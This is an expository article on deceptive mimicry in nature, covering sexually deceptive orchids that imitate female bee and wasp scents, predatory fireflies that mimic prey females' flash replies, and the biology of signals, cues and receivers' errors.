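# Deceptive mimicry: how outsiders exploit biological signals, and what this implies for AI proxies

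## What does it mean for an outsider to hijack a signal?

In deceptive mimicry, one organism imitates another's signal and benefits at the expense of whoever acts on the imitation. The English naturalist Henry Walter Bates gave the classic account in 1862, after finding harmless butterflies in the Amazon that looked like foul-tasting ones. Biologists have since described mimicry of scent, light and sound as well as colour, in plants, insects, fish and birds. They have studied four kinds especially closely: orchids that smell like female insects, predatory fireflies that flash like females of other species, harmless animals that look dangerous, and cuckoos and other birds whose young get unrelated adults to feed them.

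The orchid's victim is a male solitary bee, who spends much of the spring looking for females, largely by smell. In many solitary species, the attractant consists of waxy hydrocarbons called alkanes and alkenes, according to Schiestl and Cozzolino (2008), in *Evolution of sexual mimicry in the orchid subtribe orchidinae*. To reproduce, the male needs to find a female of his own species who is ready to mate. He can't check this directly, so he relies on the scent. Flying to it works because it usually comes from a female.

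He also has to be quick. *Advertisement of unreceptivity* (2019) describes mating in two species of mason bee as a scramble in which males outnumber females, each female mates once, and no male can guard the scattered nest holes and flowers where females turn up. *Morphology, ultrastructure and function of the sternal gland* (2025) reports that the scent of a newly emerged female is a reliable guide because it changes within days as she loses her readiness to mate. But in these bees the scent barely travels through the air, so a male has to touch another bee with his antennae to find out whether it is a receptive female. Even with no mimic nearby, males often grasp females that are past mating and risk grabbing one another.

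Animals likewise can't directly observe most of what matters to them. A bird can't find out whether an insect stings without risking the sting, and a parent can't measure its chick's hunger. *The sterile society* (2026) argues more generally that pursuing a complicated goal directly takes too much computation and energy, so living systems rely on simple indicators that correlate with it.

A measurable stand-in of this kind is called a proxy. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to biological signals and to the ranking algorithms of search engines. It is less clear whether the law also covers mimics, which come from outside the exchange that the signal serves.

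### Signals, cues and the three parties

A signal is a trait or act that evolved because it changes the behaviour of the animal that perceives it, called the receiver. A wasp's yellow and black bands are a signal because they evolved to keep predators away. A cue is a feature that others use as information although it did not evolve for that purpose. The carbon dioxide in a sleeper's breath is a cue because mosquitoes follow it, but breathing out did not evolve to attract them.

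Whether a trait is a signal depends on its history, so the same substance can be a signal in one species and not in another. Alkenes occur in the waxy outer layer of plants and insects, which mainly prevents water loss. On many female bees, they also attract males. Schiestl and Cozzolino found alkenes, at least in trace amounts, in 18 of the 20 orchid species they examined, including species that reward moths or beetles with food. The four species that rely mainly on male bees for pollination made significantly more of them. Trace amounts in an orchid's wax are probably not a signal, but the larger amounts in these four species probably are, because they most likely evolved by attracting male bees. For plants in general, Jasim, Khudair and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Plant–Animal Communication*, look for evidence that an organism produces the trait, that a relevant receiver detects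 it and responds reproducibly, that the response has consequences for the plant, and that the whole sequence occurs under natural conditions.

Usually both the sender and the receiver gain from a signal. If receivers did worse by responding, selection would favour those that ignored it. With warning colours, the standard example, the predator avoids a poisonous mouthful and the prey avoids an attack. Lehmann, Goldman and colleagues observe in *From Cues to Signals* (2014) that when such a signal is highly beneficial, a third species often evolves to exploit it.

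That third party is the mimic, which imitates the signal of another organism, the model, and gains from the receiver's response. Here, hijacking means using a signal from outside the exchange it serves, in a way that harms the receiver. Grim (2013), in *Perspectives and Debates*, describes mimicry as a "trinity" of model, mimic and selecting agent (his term for the receiver), and adds that the number of species can vary. When a harmless fly imitates a wasp and deceives a bird, there are three species. In the orchid's case there are two, because the female bee is the model and the male bee is the receiver.

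| Mimic | Signal it imitates | What the signal normally indicates | Receiver | Mimic's gain | Receiver's loss | Cost to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually deceptive orchid | Scent of a female bee or wasp, with some of her look and feel | A female of the male's own species, ready to mate | Male bee or wasp | Transport for its pollen | Time, energy and in some species sperm | Females near orchids may attract fewer males |
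| Predatory female firefly | The flash with which a female answers a courting male | A willing female of the male's own species | Male firefly of another species | A meal | His life | A possible mate |
| Harmless prey | Warning colours of a stinging or distasteful animal | Pain or poison for an attacker | Predator | Fewer attacks | A safe meal | Predators that meet many harmless copies may heed the warning less |
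| Cuckoo chick | Begging display of the host's own chicks | A hungry chick of the parents' own | Host parents | Food and care | Weeks of work for an unrelated chick, often the whole brood as well | Food, and often life |

Biologists long assumed that the orchids' deceit did male insects no harm. Then Anne Gaskett, Claire Winnick and Marie Herberstein found that male wasps visiting Australian tongue orchids waste thousands of sperm on the flowers, according to the news report *Orchid sexual deceit has male wasps in a loved-up frenzy* (2008).

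The model can also lose, even without meeting the mimic. Wong and Schiestl (2002), in *How an orchid harms its pollinator*, ran field experiments with another sexually deceptive orchid and the wasp that pollinates it. Male wasps could not tell the orchid's scent from a female's, but they learned to avoid places where the orchids grew. Females in those places therefore attracted fewer males than females with no orchids nearby, and no male tried to mate with them. A large patch of orchids reduced the number of approaches more than a small one.

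The harmless prey in the table leads the receiver to expect a cost, while the other mimics lead it to expect a benefit. Gabriel Jamie, a Cambridge zoologist, bases his classification of mimicry partly on this difference (summarised in University of Cambridge, 2017). In aggressive mimicry the mimic falsely signals a benefit to the receiver, and in Batesian mimicry a harmless species falsely signals a cost by imitating a dangerous or distasteful one. Many biologists use "aggressive" only for predators and parasites whose imitation brings a victim within reach, which fits the firefly and the cuckoo better than the orchid. Jamie also recognises mimicry of cues, whereas Grim uses "mimicry" only for signals. The cases in the table all involve signals, so they count as mimicry under either definition.

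### Exaggeration and eavesdropping

A young warbler that begs harder than its hunger warrants is exaggerating a signal, not hijacking it, because it is one of the senders whose calls the parents evolved to answer. It may well get more than its share, but it has some reason for restraint, since taking food it doesn't need deprives siblings that share many of its genes. In most species that raise their own young, begging rises with short-term need (Lichtenstein and Dearborn 2004).

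A brood parasite is an animal that leaves its young for another species, the host, to raise. Its chick is unrelated to the adults that feed it and usually to its nestmates. Dearborn and Lichtenstein (2002) point out that this can change what a chick loses by begging, and therefore how honestly it begs. But a parasitic chick can hijack the signal without overstating its hunger. Lichtenstein and Dearborn consider the possibility that parasitic nestlings beg intensely because they need more food. Such a chick would still be a hijacker, because the host parents would be mistaking it for their own.

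Eavesdropping also differs from hijacking, in which the outsider sends the signal and harms the receiver. Male túngara frogs call at night to attract females, and fringe-lipped bats follow the calls and eat the callers. The bat is an outsider that profits from a signal that did not evolve for its benefit. But it harms the sender rather than the receiver, and it does so without imitating anything. The call still accurately indicates where a male frog is.

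### The two errors

A receiver that may meet mimics can make two kinds of error. A false positive is accepting a mimic's signal, as when a male bee tries to mate with a flower or a bird avoids a harmless fly because it is striped like a wasp. A false negative is rejecting a genuine signal, as when the bee flies past a real female or the bird attacks a real wasp.

Genuine signals vary, so a receiver has to tolerate some departure from the signal it expects. The limit of that tolerance is its acceptance threshold. Copies are imperfect too, and Dalziell and Welbergen (2016) argue in *Mimicry for all modalities* that imperfect mimicry should be the norm. Grim attributes the receiver's confusion to thresholds that are too permissive. That is true of a single encounter with a mimic, but a stricter threshold would also reject more genuine signals, and the harm from each kind of error varies greatly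 from case to case.

### When does a resemblance count as mimicry?

Any two species resemble each other in some way, so resemblance alone is weak evidence of mimicry. Grim, who studies cuckoos and their hosts, makes this case in a commentary on the German ethologist Wolfgang Wickler. He argues that researchers must measure the resemblance as the receiver perceives it, show that the receiver responds because of it, show that the mimic benefits, and rule out other reasons for the resemblance.

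People can't reliably judge the likeness by eye, because many birds see ultraviolet light and have four types of colour-sensitive cone where people have three. Two eggs that look identical to a person may look quite different to a warbler, and the reverse can also happen. Jamie (2020), in *Multimodal mimicry of hosts in a radiation of parasitic finches*, criticises earlier work on African finches on these grounds. Observers had reported for decades that parasitic nestlings looked and sounded like the host's young, but they couldn't test this from a bird's perspective. Selection acts on the difference the receiver perceives between model and mimic, according to *Aggressive mimicry in a coral reef fish*, so a copy works once that difference is too small for the receiver to notice.

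Grim goes further and would judge mimicry by the receiver's behaviour. He imagines two parasites, one whose eggs closely resemble the host's and one whose eggs don't. If hosts often throw out the close copies and seldom throw out the poor ones, he argues, then the poor copies are the better mimics, because the function of mimicry is to confuse the host. This is a useful corrective to judging by resemblance, but acceptance alone doesn't establish mimicry. A host that accepts every egg, whatever its colour, hasn't been fooled by a likeness, so Grim also insists on experiments that alter the supposedly mimetic trait.

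Such experiments can test whether a signal works because of what it resembles. The round spots on butterfly wings deter birds, and generations of authors took them for imitation eyes because they come in pairs and look to people like a predator's eyes. Martin Stevens and colleagues made artificial prey and varied the shape, number and symmetry of the spots. Conspicuous, high-contrast spots deterred birds whether or not they resembled eyes. The model, the mimic and the receiver had all seemed obvious, and the spots did benefit their bearer, but the benefit did not depend on the resemblance.

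Even where a resemblance does matter, researchers can focus on the wrong part of it. Adult cuckoos look like sparrowhawks, and experiments in England found that the bars on a cuckoo's underside reduced attacks by small birds defending their nests. Grim and two colleagues repeated the test in Slovakia and also varied eye colour, since both cuckoos and sparrowhawks have conspicuous yellow eyes. Together the two traits explained 66% of the variation in the hosts' behaviour, and eye colour accounted for 95% of that. The bars made the Slovak hosts more aggressive, the opposite of their effect in England. Sparrowhawks were common at the English site but absent from the Slovak one, and Grim's explanation is that English warblers take a barred bird for a hawk, while Slovak warblers take it for a cuckoo.

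The last requirement, ruling out other explanations, eliminates many apparent cases of mimicry. Species may look alike because they eat the same food or hide their eggs from the same predators, or by chance, since birds' eggs and plumage contain few of the colours birds can see. Sometimes mimicry would not work against the receiver's defence. Some reed warblers abandon a cuckoo chick because it stays in the nest too long, and looking or sounding more like a warbler chick would not prevent this. Grim therefore does not count the existing similarities between warbler and cuckoo chicks as mimicry.

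Grim and Wickler disagree about whether a resemblance inherited from a common ancestor counts as mimicry. Indigobirds and whydahs, parasitic finches of the genus *Vidua*, lay plain white eggs in the nests of related finches whose eggs are also plain white. The hosts can't easily tell the eggs apart, so they accept them. Wickler considers this mimicry because the host confuses the two. Grim considers it a by-product of descent, since both groups probably inherited white eggs from a shared ancestor and the resemblance could arise without any host rejecting an egg.

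Whether the resemblance is called mimicry makes little difference to the host, which raises another species' chick either way, but it matters a good deal for what we can infer about the past. The resemblance is evidence of an arms race between the two species if it arose because hosts threw out the worse copies generation after generation, but not if both species inherited it.

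## How does an orchid get a male insect to mate with its flower?

An orchid can't have inherited its likeness to a female bee from an ancestor it shares with bees, so common descent doesn't complicate this case as it does the case of the parasitic finches' white eggs. Chemists have also traced the most important part of the resemblance to particular compounds.

Several hundred orchid species attract male insects by imitating females. Many grow in Australia or around the Mediterranean, and each usually depends on one or a few insect species, mostly solitary bees and wasps. According to *On the success of a swindle* (Schiestl, 2005), two naturalists, Pouyanne and Coleman, independently discovered in the early twentieth century that the males were trying to mate with the flowers. Coleman, who worked in Australia, also found that wasps could locate flowers hidden from view, and concluded that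 they were following a scent.

### From scent to pollen transfer

The male usually detects the flower by smell. Flightless female thynnine wasps in Australia release a scent and wait for a winged male to carry them off. The males approach an orchid in the same zigzag flight they use to follow a plume of scent. Different compounds may work at different distances. Male *Colletes* bees pollinate *Ophrys exaltata*, a European orchid that gives off linalool, a common flower scent. Linalool alone rarely led males to attempt mating, but they made more contact when researchers added 12 waxy hydrocarbons. Perkins, Hayashi and colleagues (2023), in *The volatile chemistry of orchid pollination*, infer that linalool attracts the bees from a distance and the hydrocarbons set off mating behaviour at close range.

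Sight helps guide the male's landing. His target is usually the lip, an enlarged petal that is often dark, hairy or shiny. On the mirror orchid, *Ophrys speculum*, a glossy blue patch imitates a female wasp's wings and a reddish fringe imitates her body hair, according to *Speciation, pattern recognition and the maximization of pollination* (Paulus, 2019). The lip of an Australian tongue orchid (*Cryptostylis*) doesn't look much like a wasp to people, but Gaskett and Herberstein's *Colour mimicry and sexual deception by Tongue orchids (Cryptostylis)* analysed four species and found that the lip and the female are effectively the same colour to a wasp.

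After landing, the male has to find the supposed female's head quickly, because rivals may arrive. Paulus reports that males judge where it is from the direction of the body hairs, which the hairs on the flower's lip imitate. In one group of *Ophrys* species the male picks up pollen on his head, and in another he faces the other way and picks it up on the tip of his abdomen. Touch is the least understood part of the sequence. Nobody has established how much the arrangement of hairs differs between orchid species, or whether it works without the scent.

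The male then grips the flower and probes it with the tip of his abdomen, as he would a female. Botanists call this pseudocopulation. An orchid's male and female organs form a single structure, the column, and its pollen comes in packets called pollinia. If the insect touches the column in the right place, a packet sticks to him. In *Sexually deceptive orchids with distinct flower morphologies elicit different behaviours*, De Jager, Reiter and colleagues (2025) observed this on *Caladenia cardiochila*, an Australian spider orchid. A male typically got stuck against the column for a moment and pulled the packet loose as he twisted free.

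Most mating attempts don't help the plant reproduce. De Jager and colleagues saw 45 attempts on this orchid, and only 5 removed any pollen. An earlier study of another Australian species found a similar rate, 12.8% of 250 attempts. Visits can also be rare. *Chemical communication in the reproductive biology of Ophrys sphegodes* (Ayasse, Schiestl and colleagues, 1997) reports that pollinators had visited fewer than 5% of 887 plants in one Austrian population of the early spider orchid, *Ophrys sphegodes*.

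To deliver the pollen, the male has to repeat the mistake on another flower. In the early spider orchid, this flower is almost always on another plant, because the male has normally left the first plant before the pollen packet can pollinate anything. A newly removed packet sits at the wrong angle to reach the next flower's stigma, the surface that receives pollen. It bends into position as it dries, which took a median of 152 seconds in the seven cases that Ayasse and colleagues timed. The male spends only about 10 seconds on the first flower, 6 on the second and 3 on the third, with about 6 seconds between flowers.

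### How chemists identified the scents

*Ophrys* flowers give off more than 100 compounds. For years chemists compared lists of these compounds with lists from female bees and found no convincing match, because they couldn't tell which compounds mattered to a male.

Researchers use a male's antenna to detect which of the flower's compounds he can smell. A gas chromatograph vaporises an extract of the flower and sends it through a long, thin tube, and the compounds come out one after another. Part of the stream goes to an instrument that records each compound, and the rest passes over the antenna, which is connected to electrodes. If the antenna produces a voltage when a compound arrives, the male can smell that compound. The researchers then identify it, synthesise it, put it on a dummy in the field and count how many males approach, land and try to mate. The field test is needed because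 a compound that stimulates the antenna may still not attract the insect.

*Evolution of reproductive strategies in the sexually deceptive orchid Ophrys sphegodes* (2000) reports that 24 of the early spider orchid's compounds triggered responses in the antennae of male *Andrena nigroaenea*, the solitary bee that pollinates it. Field tests narrowed the list further. In *Sex pheromone mimicry in the early spider orchid (Ophrys sphegodes)*, Schiestl, Ayasse and colleagues (2000) scented dummies with extracts from the orchid's lip or from the skin of virgin female bees. Both kinds drew significantly more reactions than odourless dummies. In tests of synthetic blends, alkenes attracted males, alkanes alone did no better than no scent, and the two together worked best. Perkins and colleagues count 14 hydrocarbons in the synthetic blend that first attracted the bees in the field, whereas Paulus,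 who took part in the work, counts 16 compounds.

The orchid's leaves contain mostly the same hydrocarbons, but in different proportions, so the signal depends on the proportions rather than on any unusual compound. The position of the double bond in each alkene also helps determine which bee species responds. An orchid whose wax already contained such compounds would have needed only a change in their amounts to begin attracting males.

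The Australian orchid *Chiloglottis trapeziformis*, by contrast, attracts its wasp with a single compound. Only this compound stimulated the male's antenna, and Schiestl, Peakall and colleagues found in *The Chemistry of Sexual Deception in an Orchid-Wasp Pollination System* that the female wasp also produces it. The compound, named chiloglottone, was the first known natural product of its class. In field tests, synthetic chiloglottone alone was as attractive as orchid extracts, whole flowers or female wasps. Researchers later found five related compounds in other *Chiloglottis* species, and each of the 11 species they examined made one or two of the six.

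Both orchids copy the signal's chemistry exactly, but they needn't match its strength. Schiestl reports that a *Chiloglottis trapeziformis* flower is larger than the female wasp and makes up to 100 times as much chiloglottone.

### A scent that may form in the air

The tongue orchids took longer to understand. All five Australian species rely on males of one wasp, *Lissopimpla excelsa*, and chemists had found an acid in the flowers that made the males approach but not mate. Phillips, van Kints and colleagues (2025), in *Pollination by sexual deception via pro‐pheromone mimicry?*, looked for the missing part of the scent in *Cryptostylis ovata*. They offered wasps separate pieces of the flower and found that the middle and tip of the lip were the most attractive. These parts contained two unusual alkenes, one of which was also the main alkene in female wasps.

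The alkenes did induce some mating attempts when the team combined them with the acid on a red, 3D-printed dummy flower, but only in very large amounts. The researchers suspected that the alkenes were raw material for the attractant. In air, a long alkene can break at its double bond into aldehydes, which are smaller and evaporate more easily. Several insects are known to release a compound, called a pro-pheromone, that turns into a sex attractant after it leaves their glands. The team therefore tested the aldehydes that these two alkenes would yield.

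| Scent on the dummy | Three-minute trials | Males that approached without landing | Males that landed | Of those, males that tried to mate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acid alone | 12 | 21 | 1 | 0 |
| Alkenes alone | 12 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| Aldehydes alone | 12 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Acid with a large dose of alkenes | 19 | 23 | 14 | 2 |
| Acid with a trace of aldehydes | 12 | 19 | 27 | 8 |

The last two blends are directly comparable because the team tested them over the same two days. With the aldehydes, about three times as many males landed per trial, at roughly a thousandth of the alkene dose. Nearly 30% of those that landed tried to mate, but that figure rests on only eight males. An earlier study recorded a similar rate, 33%, on first visits to real flowers.

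If the explanation is right, the orchid imitates the female insect's alkenes, which then react with air to form aldehydes. This fits the finding that females carry plenty of the alkenes and only traces of the aldehydes. But the experiments established only which compounds attract the males. They didn't show where the flower's aldehydes come from, and the orchid may make them itself. Phillips and colleagues propose treating flowers with antioxidants, which should reduce the aldehydes if they form in the air.

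### Two flower shapes, one wasp

If scent is so important, a flower might not need to look like a female. De Jager and colleagues could test this because two very different spider orchids attract the same wasp. *Caladenia cardiochila* has a small flower with an insect-like lip. The endangered *C. lowanensis* has a much larger flower whose long sepals, the outermost parts of the flower, end in dark, swollen clubs. The team moved picked flowers around the landscape, recorded how the wasps responded, and sequenced DNA from 41 captured wasps, which all belonged to one species.

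The males were about equally likely to land on the two orchids and to try to mate with them, but on different parts of the flower. All 45 mating attempts on *C. cardiochila* were on the lip. On *C. lowanensis*, 24 of 25 were on the clubs, which are at the ends of the sepals, well away from the column. When the researchers dissected the flowers, the wasps still went mainly to the lip of *C. cardiochila* and the clubs of *C. lowanensis*. A male evidently tries to mate with whatever part of the flower carries the scent, whether or not it looks like an insect.

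Mating with a club doesn't move any pollen. On *C. lowanensis*, wasps removed or deposited pollen only while they were on the lip, with their heads down as if feeding. The lip carried about 10 micrograms of sugar, and the team found none on *C. cardiochila*. The sexual scent apparently brings the wasp to the flower, and a trace of food then puts him in position to transfer pollen. The team saw only one wasp remove pollen from *C. lowanensis* and one deposit it, so the evidence is limited. There is better evidence from a related orchid, *Caladenia robinsonii*. Of the wasps that landed on it, 57% tried to mate with the sepal tips and 27% tried to feed from the base of the lip, and *Sexual attraction with pollination during feeding behaviour* associates the feeding with pollen transfer.

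The less direct method doesn't seem to reduce pollination of *C. lowanensis* much. In the one year when it flowered at the study site, 11% of its flowers received pollen, compared with 11% to 29% for *C. cardiochila* across different sites and years. Sharing a wasp also puts the two species at risk of hybridizing, since their crosses produce viable seed. Most sexually deceptive orchids avoid this by attracting different insects.

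### How scent differences defeat learned avoidance

In some solitary bees, a male that has tried to mate with a female learns her individual scent and then avoids her. He does the same after trying to mate with a flower.

Ayasse and colleagues demonstrated this with the early spider orchid. They offered a flower to patrolling males for three minutes, took it away, and put it back in the same place two minutes later. The males then made significantly fewer attempts to mate with it. The flower became more attractive again when the team moved it to an area with other males, so it hadn't run out of scent. A fresh flower in the original place was as attractive as the first had been, even if it came from the same plant.

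The males might have recognised the flower by sight, or marked it with their own scent to repel rivals. To check, the researchers hid a flower beneath a dead, odourless female bee, where the males could smell it but not see or touch it. They then replaced the flower with one from another plant and kept the same dead bee. The bee looked the same and would still have carried any mark, but the males were as eager as before. They must have learned the scent of the first flower.

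Flowers on the same plant smell different enough for a male to try more than one. In the early spider orchid, 67% of the males that visited one flower returned to visit a second on the same plant. The scents differ partly in their aldehydes and esters, which aren't the compounds that mainly attract the bee. The scent can therefore vary between flowers, as it does between females, and still resemble a female's. However, the compounds that the bee's antennae detect vary less between plants than those they don't.

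Sight matters more in *Ophrys heldreichii*, a Cretan orchid that long-horned bees pollinate. The markings on its lip differ from plant to plant but are nearly identical on flowers of the same plant. When Paulus and colleagues offered a flower to a group of 10 to 15 males, the bees lost interest within about 20 minutes. A flower from a new plant revived their interest immediately, but the first flower attracted only one male when it was offered again after half an hour. When offered two flowers at once, the males favoured one over the other by about nine landings to one if the flowers came from different plants, but by only two to one if they came from the same plant.

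Variation between flowers thus gets a plant visits it would otherwise lose, but it's harder to show that the variation evolved for that reason. In the early spider orchid, differences between flowers on the same plant supposedly help by bringing the male back for a second flower. In the Cretan orchid, similarity between flowers on the same plant supposedly helps by sending him to another plant, which prevents self-pollination. Both explanations are plausible, but if either pattern can count as an advantage, finding one isn't strong evidence of selection. Schiestl suggests that rare scents have an advantage because males learn to avoid common ones sooner. He adds that this is hard to test for something as complex as a scent, and studies of colour in orchids that falsely signal food have given mixed results.

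Variation also stops working eventually. In experiments with three *Ophrys* species, including the Cretan one, Paulus and colleagues found that a new plant revived the males' interest only two or three times before the males ignored the orchids altogether. Thynnine wasps learn to avoid the place where they met an orchid, but apparently for no more than a day.

### What the insects lose

The old assumption that the orchids are harmless may be nearly true for many insects. A male spends ten seconds on an early spider orchid, and where few plants get any visits, most bees probably aren't deceived often.

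The harm is clearer for the wasps that waste sperm on tongue orchids. *Orchid sexual deceit provokes ejaculation* (Gaskett, Winnick and Herberstein, 2008) reports that the orchid species that provoke ejaculation also have the highest pollination success. Few orchids do this. Besides tongue orchids, Phillips and colleagues list only one confirmed case, a South African orchid that deceives a beetle.

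A male wasp that mates with an orchid wastes some of his sperm. In *Orchid sexual deceit affects pollinator sperm transfer* (2020), Brunton Martin, O'Hanlon and Gaskett compared male *Lissopimpla excelsa* from places with and without tongue orchids. On average, a male had about 50,000 sperm and used about a tenth of them in one encounter. Males that were allowed to mate with a flower had significantly less sperm left than males that weren't. A single mistake leaves a wasp with most of his supply, but several in quick succession could seriously reduce it. The study didn't measure how fast males replace sperm in the wild or how many fewer offspring they have.

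Males from places with orchids also released less sperm on the flowers than males that had never encountered orchids. They may have learned to be wary, or their populations may have evolved to avoid running out of sperm. Brunton Martin and colleagues suggest a third possibility, that males release less sperm per mating when there seem to be many females around, whether those are wasps or flowers. If so, the smaller ejaculate needn't be a defence against orchids. Raising males from both kinds of place under the same conditions would help show whether the difference is learned or inherited.

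Orchids can also harm female insects, because males learn to avoid places with orchids. A flightless female can't easily move elsewhere, so a patch of orchids could delay or prevent her mating. But Wong and Schiestl's field experiments counted males' visits over short periods and did not establish how many females never mated. If males forget the place within a day, the orchids may only delay mating for many females.

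### Unmated females and the supply of males

Gaskett and colleagues point to a reason why an orchid may not run short of male pollinators even if it leaves many females unmated. Bees and wasps are haplodiploid, which means that fertilised eggs develop into daughters and unfertilised eggs into sons. A female that never mates can therefore still produce sons that can pollinate orchids.

Suppose that 100 females each leave ten surviving offspring, and that mated females have equal numbers of sons and daughters. If all of them mate, they produce 500 sons and 500 daughters. If orchids prevent 20 of them from mating, a species in which every offspring needs a father produces 400 of each. A haplodiploid species, in which unmated females still produce sons, has 600 sons and 400 daughters. The number of males rises, as the hypothesis predicts, but the number of daughters falls by a fifth in both species.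 Haplodiploidy therefore doesn't protect the insects from the loss of females, and fewer females may mean fewer offspring of both sexes later. The extra males could partly compensate by making it easier for the remaining females to find a mate.

The hypothesis predicts a higher proportion of males where orchids grow. Brunton Martin, Gaskett and O'Hanlon (2021), in *Museum records indicate male bias in pollinators of sexually deceptive orchids*, looked for this pattern in museum specimens and digital records of *Lissopimpla excelsa*. Records from sites with orchids included a significantly higher proportion of males than records from sites without them. The proportion was also higher than in a related wasp that lives in the same areas but isn't deceived by orchids. This comparison is useful because a habitat or collecting method that favoured male wasps in general should have affected both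 species.

The survey still can't show that the orchids caused the difference. Tongue orchids may thrive where male wasps are already plentiful. The records could also be biased, since orchids draw males to places where people are likely to see them. Comparison with the related wasp wouldn't reveal this bias, because the flowers don't attract that species. The survey also didn't measure whether females near orchids go unmated more often, which is supposed to produce the extra sons. A stronger test would add orchids to some sites or remove them from others, then track the females' matings and the sex ratio of their offspring over several generations.

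It's also uncertain whether haplodiploidy explains why orchids deceive mainly bees and wasps. All bees and wasps are haplodiploid, so any other trait they share could also explain the pattern, and Schiestl suggests that their behaviour may be the reason. Some orchids deceive beetles and flies, in which a female generally has to mate to have any offspring. These include the beetle that ejaculates on the South African orchid, so haplodiploidy can't be necessary for the deception, even when it makes the male waste sperm.

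## How do predatory fireflies lure males of other species?

Most adult fireflies don't eat, but in several species of the American genus *Photuris*, the females feed on males of other firefly species, mainly in the genus *Photinus*. The females lure these males by mimicking replies to their courtship flashes.

### The courtship code

In a typical *Photinus* species, the male flies low after dark, repeating a pattern of flashes. The female sits on a plant and answers with a flash or glow. He turns towards her and flashes again, and the exchange continues until he lands nearby and walks up to her.

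The male's flash pattern and the female's answer both vary between species. Lloyd (1969) listed the features that experiments had found to matter in one species or another, which were the length, rate and number of the male's flashes and the delay before the female's answer. In *Photinus carolinus*, for example, the male gives four to eight pulses half a second apart and then goes dark for six to nine seconds. The female answers with a double flash about three seconds after his last pulse, according to Lewis, Faust and De Cock (2012), in *The Dark Side of the Light Show*. In many other species the female answers with a single flash, so the male has little besides its timing to tell him whether she belongs to his species.

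Lloyd searched for females by imitating the males' flash patterns with a pocket flashlight, and females answered from as far as 12 metres away.

### A predator's answer

The naturalist H. S. Barber saw *Photuris* females answer *Photinus* males and asked, "Does she lure him to serve as her repast?" Lloyd (1965) later described, in *Aggressive Mimicry in Photuris*, five times when *Photuris* females answered his flashlight. He recorded the temperature in three of these cases because it affects the timing of flashes.

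| *Photinus* species or group that Lloyd was imitating | Answer from the *Photuris* female | Comparison with the real female's answer |
|---|---|---|
| *P. ignitus* | One flash after 5.5 seconds, at 14°C | Same flash and delay |
| *P. pyralis* | A flash after 2.2 seconds, at 21°C | Same delay |
| *P. collustrans* group | One long pulse after about 1 second | Same length and delay |
| *P. consanguineus* group | One pulse about 1 second after the male's second pulse | Similar |
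| *P. consimilis* group | Two long pulses after 5 seconds, at about 22°C | Unknown, because Lloyd found no real females |

In the last case he tested the answer on males instead. He copied it with his flashlight and attracted several of them, but not all.

Lloyd watched only the fourth female while she was hunting. In half an hour she answered twelve passing males, and all of them came at least part of the way toward her. She dimmed her flashes as they got closer. Eight came within a metre before she stopped answering, two flew into the grass below her, and one flew into a stream. The last landed about 7 centimetres away. After the two had exchanged a few more flashes, Lloyd turned on his light and found her holding the male and chewing on the shield behind his head.

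These observations answered Barber's question but left open whether one female could deceive more than one species. In a 1975 study of *Photuris versicolor*, Lloyd found that females adjusted their answers to males of four species and seldom answered more than ten males without catching one. Maquitico, Coronado and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive Seduction by Femme Fatale Fireflies and Its Avoidance by Males*, give Lloyd's capture rates for the four species as 4%, 9%, 20% and 54%. If these are percentages of the males answered, a female would have needed about 25 answers per catch at the lowest rate, so the figure of ten can't apply to all four species. Lloyd didn't explain why the rates differed.

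### Separate imitations or one flexible response?

A female that answers four species differently might have evolved four separate imitations, in which case she would have to recognise each male's pattern and give the matching reply. Or she might have a single flexible response that adjusts its timing to whatever rhythm she sees, which biologists call entrainment.

In *Flash behavior of female Photuris versicolor fireflies*, Vencl, Blasko and Carlson (1994) tested whether females have a set reply for each prey species. They showed simulated male flashes to females whose age, mating history and experience of flashes they knew. If the replies were set, different females should have answered the same pattern after similar delays, and those delays should have matched those of the prey's own females. Instead, the delays varied from one *Photuris* female to another and corresponded little to those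 of other species in the area. The researchers concluded that the females time their flashes to any rhythmic pattern.

Lloyd's field observations fit separate imitations better, since delays as different as one second and 5.5 seconds matched those of the prey species' own females. But he didn't identify which species his *Photuris* specimens belonged to, so they may have answered males differently from *P. versicolor*. In *A naturalist's long walk among shadows* (Lloyd, 2018), he treated the answers mainly as evolved imitations but allowed that in a few cases females might improvise an answer and then refine it.

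How closely a female needs to match the delay depends on how much error the males tolerate. Godin, Waddington and Cratsley simulated courtships in *Effects of simulated firefly courtships on predatory Photuris fireflies and their prey*, and their results suggest that male *Photinus ignitus* don't use the delay to detect impostors. If other prey are as tolerant, a roughly timed answer would often be good enough, and selection would do little to improve the timing.

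If females have a separate imitation for each prey species, each imitation would have had to evolve separately, whereas a flexible response could work even on a species that the predator's ancestors had never met. Researchers could test this by showing *P. versicolor* females the flash patterns of fireflies from another region. Females with only a set of evolved imitations should have no suitable answer to an unfamiliar pattern.

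Mating changes which flashes females answer. *Photuris lugubris Female Fireflies Hunt Males of the Synchronous Firefly Photinus palaciosi* (Maquitico Rocha, 2024) describes a 1975 experiment in which virgin *P. versicolor* females answered artificial flashes like those of their own males and almost entirely ignored those of a prey species. After mating, they did the reverse. Vencl and colleagues also found that mated females answered other species more often. But females don't need to mate before they will eat prey, since virgins quickly attacked *Photinus* males that researchers put in front of them.

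### What the predator gets from her prey

A male *Photinus* is a big meal, nearly two-thirds the size of the female that catches him, but his chemical defences may matter more to her than the food. In *Chemical egg defense in Photuris firefly "femmes fatales"*, González, Hare and Eisner offered two males each to 53 mated females and gave 49 others only water. The extra food made little difference, at least in captivity. The two groups lived about equally long, 16 and 17 days on average, and didn't differ significantly in weight at death or number of eggs laid.

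The fed females did gain lucibufagins, bitter and toxic steroids that *Photuris* can't make. Thomas Eisner, an entomologist at Cornell University, and his colleagues found these compounds in every *Photinus* they examined. They also found them in adult *Photuris* females, but not in those that had just emerged from their pupae, which suggested that the females got the compounds by eating *Photinus*.

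To find out whether the compounds protected the predator, Eisner's team offered *Photuris* females to jumping spiders. The spiders ate females that had never eaten *Photinus*, according to Discover's *Femmes Fatales Fireflies*. They immediately dropped females that had eaten a *Photinus* male or received only lucibufagins. The lucibufagin result shows that these steroids alone were enough to repel the spiders. Eisner estimated that eating a single male could protect a female from spiders for the rest of her life.

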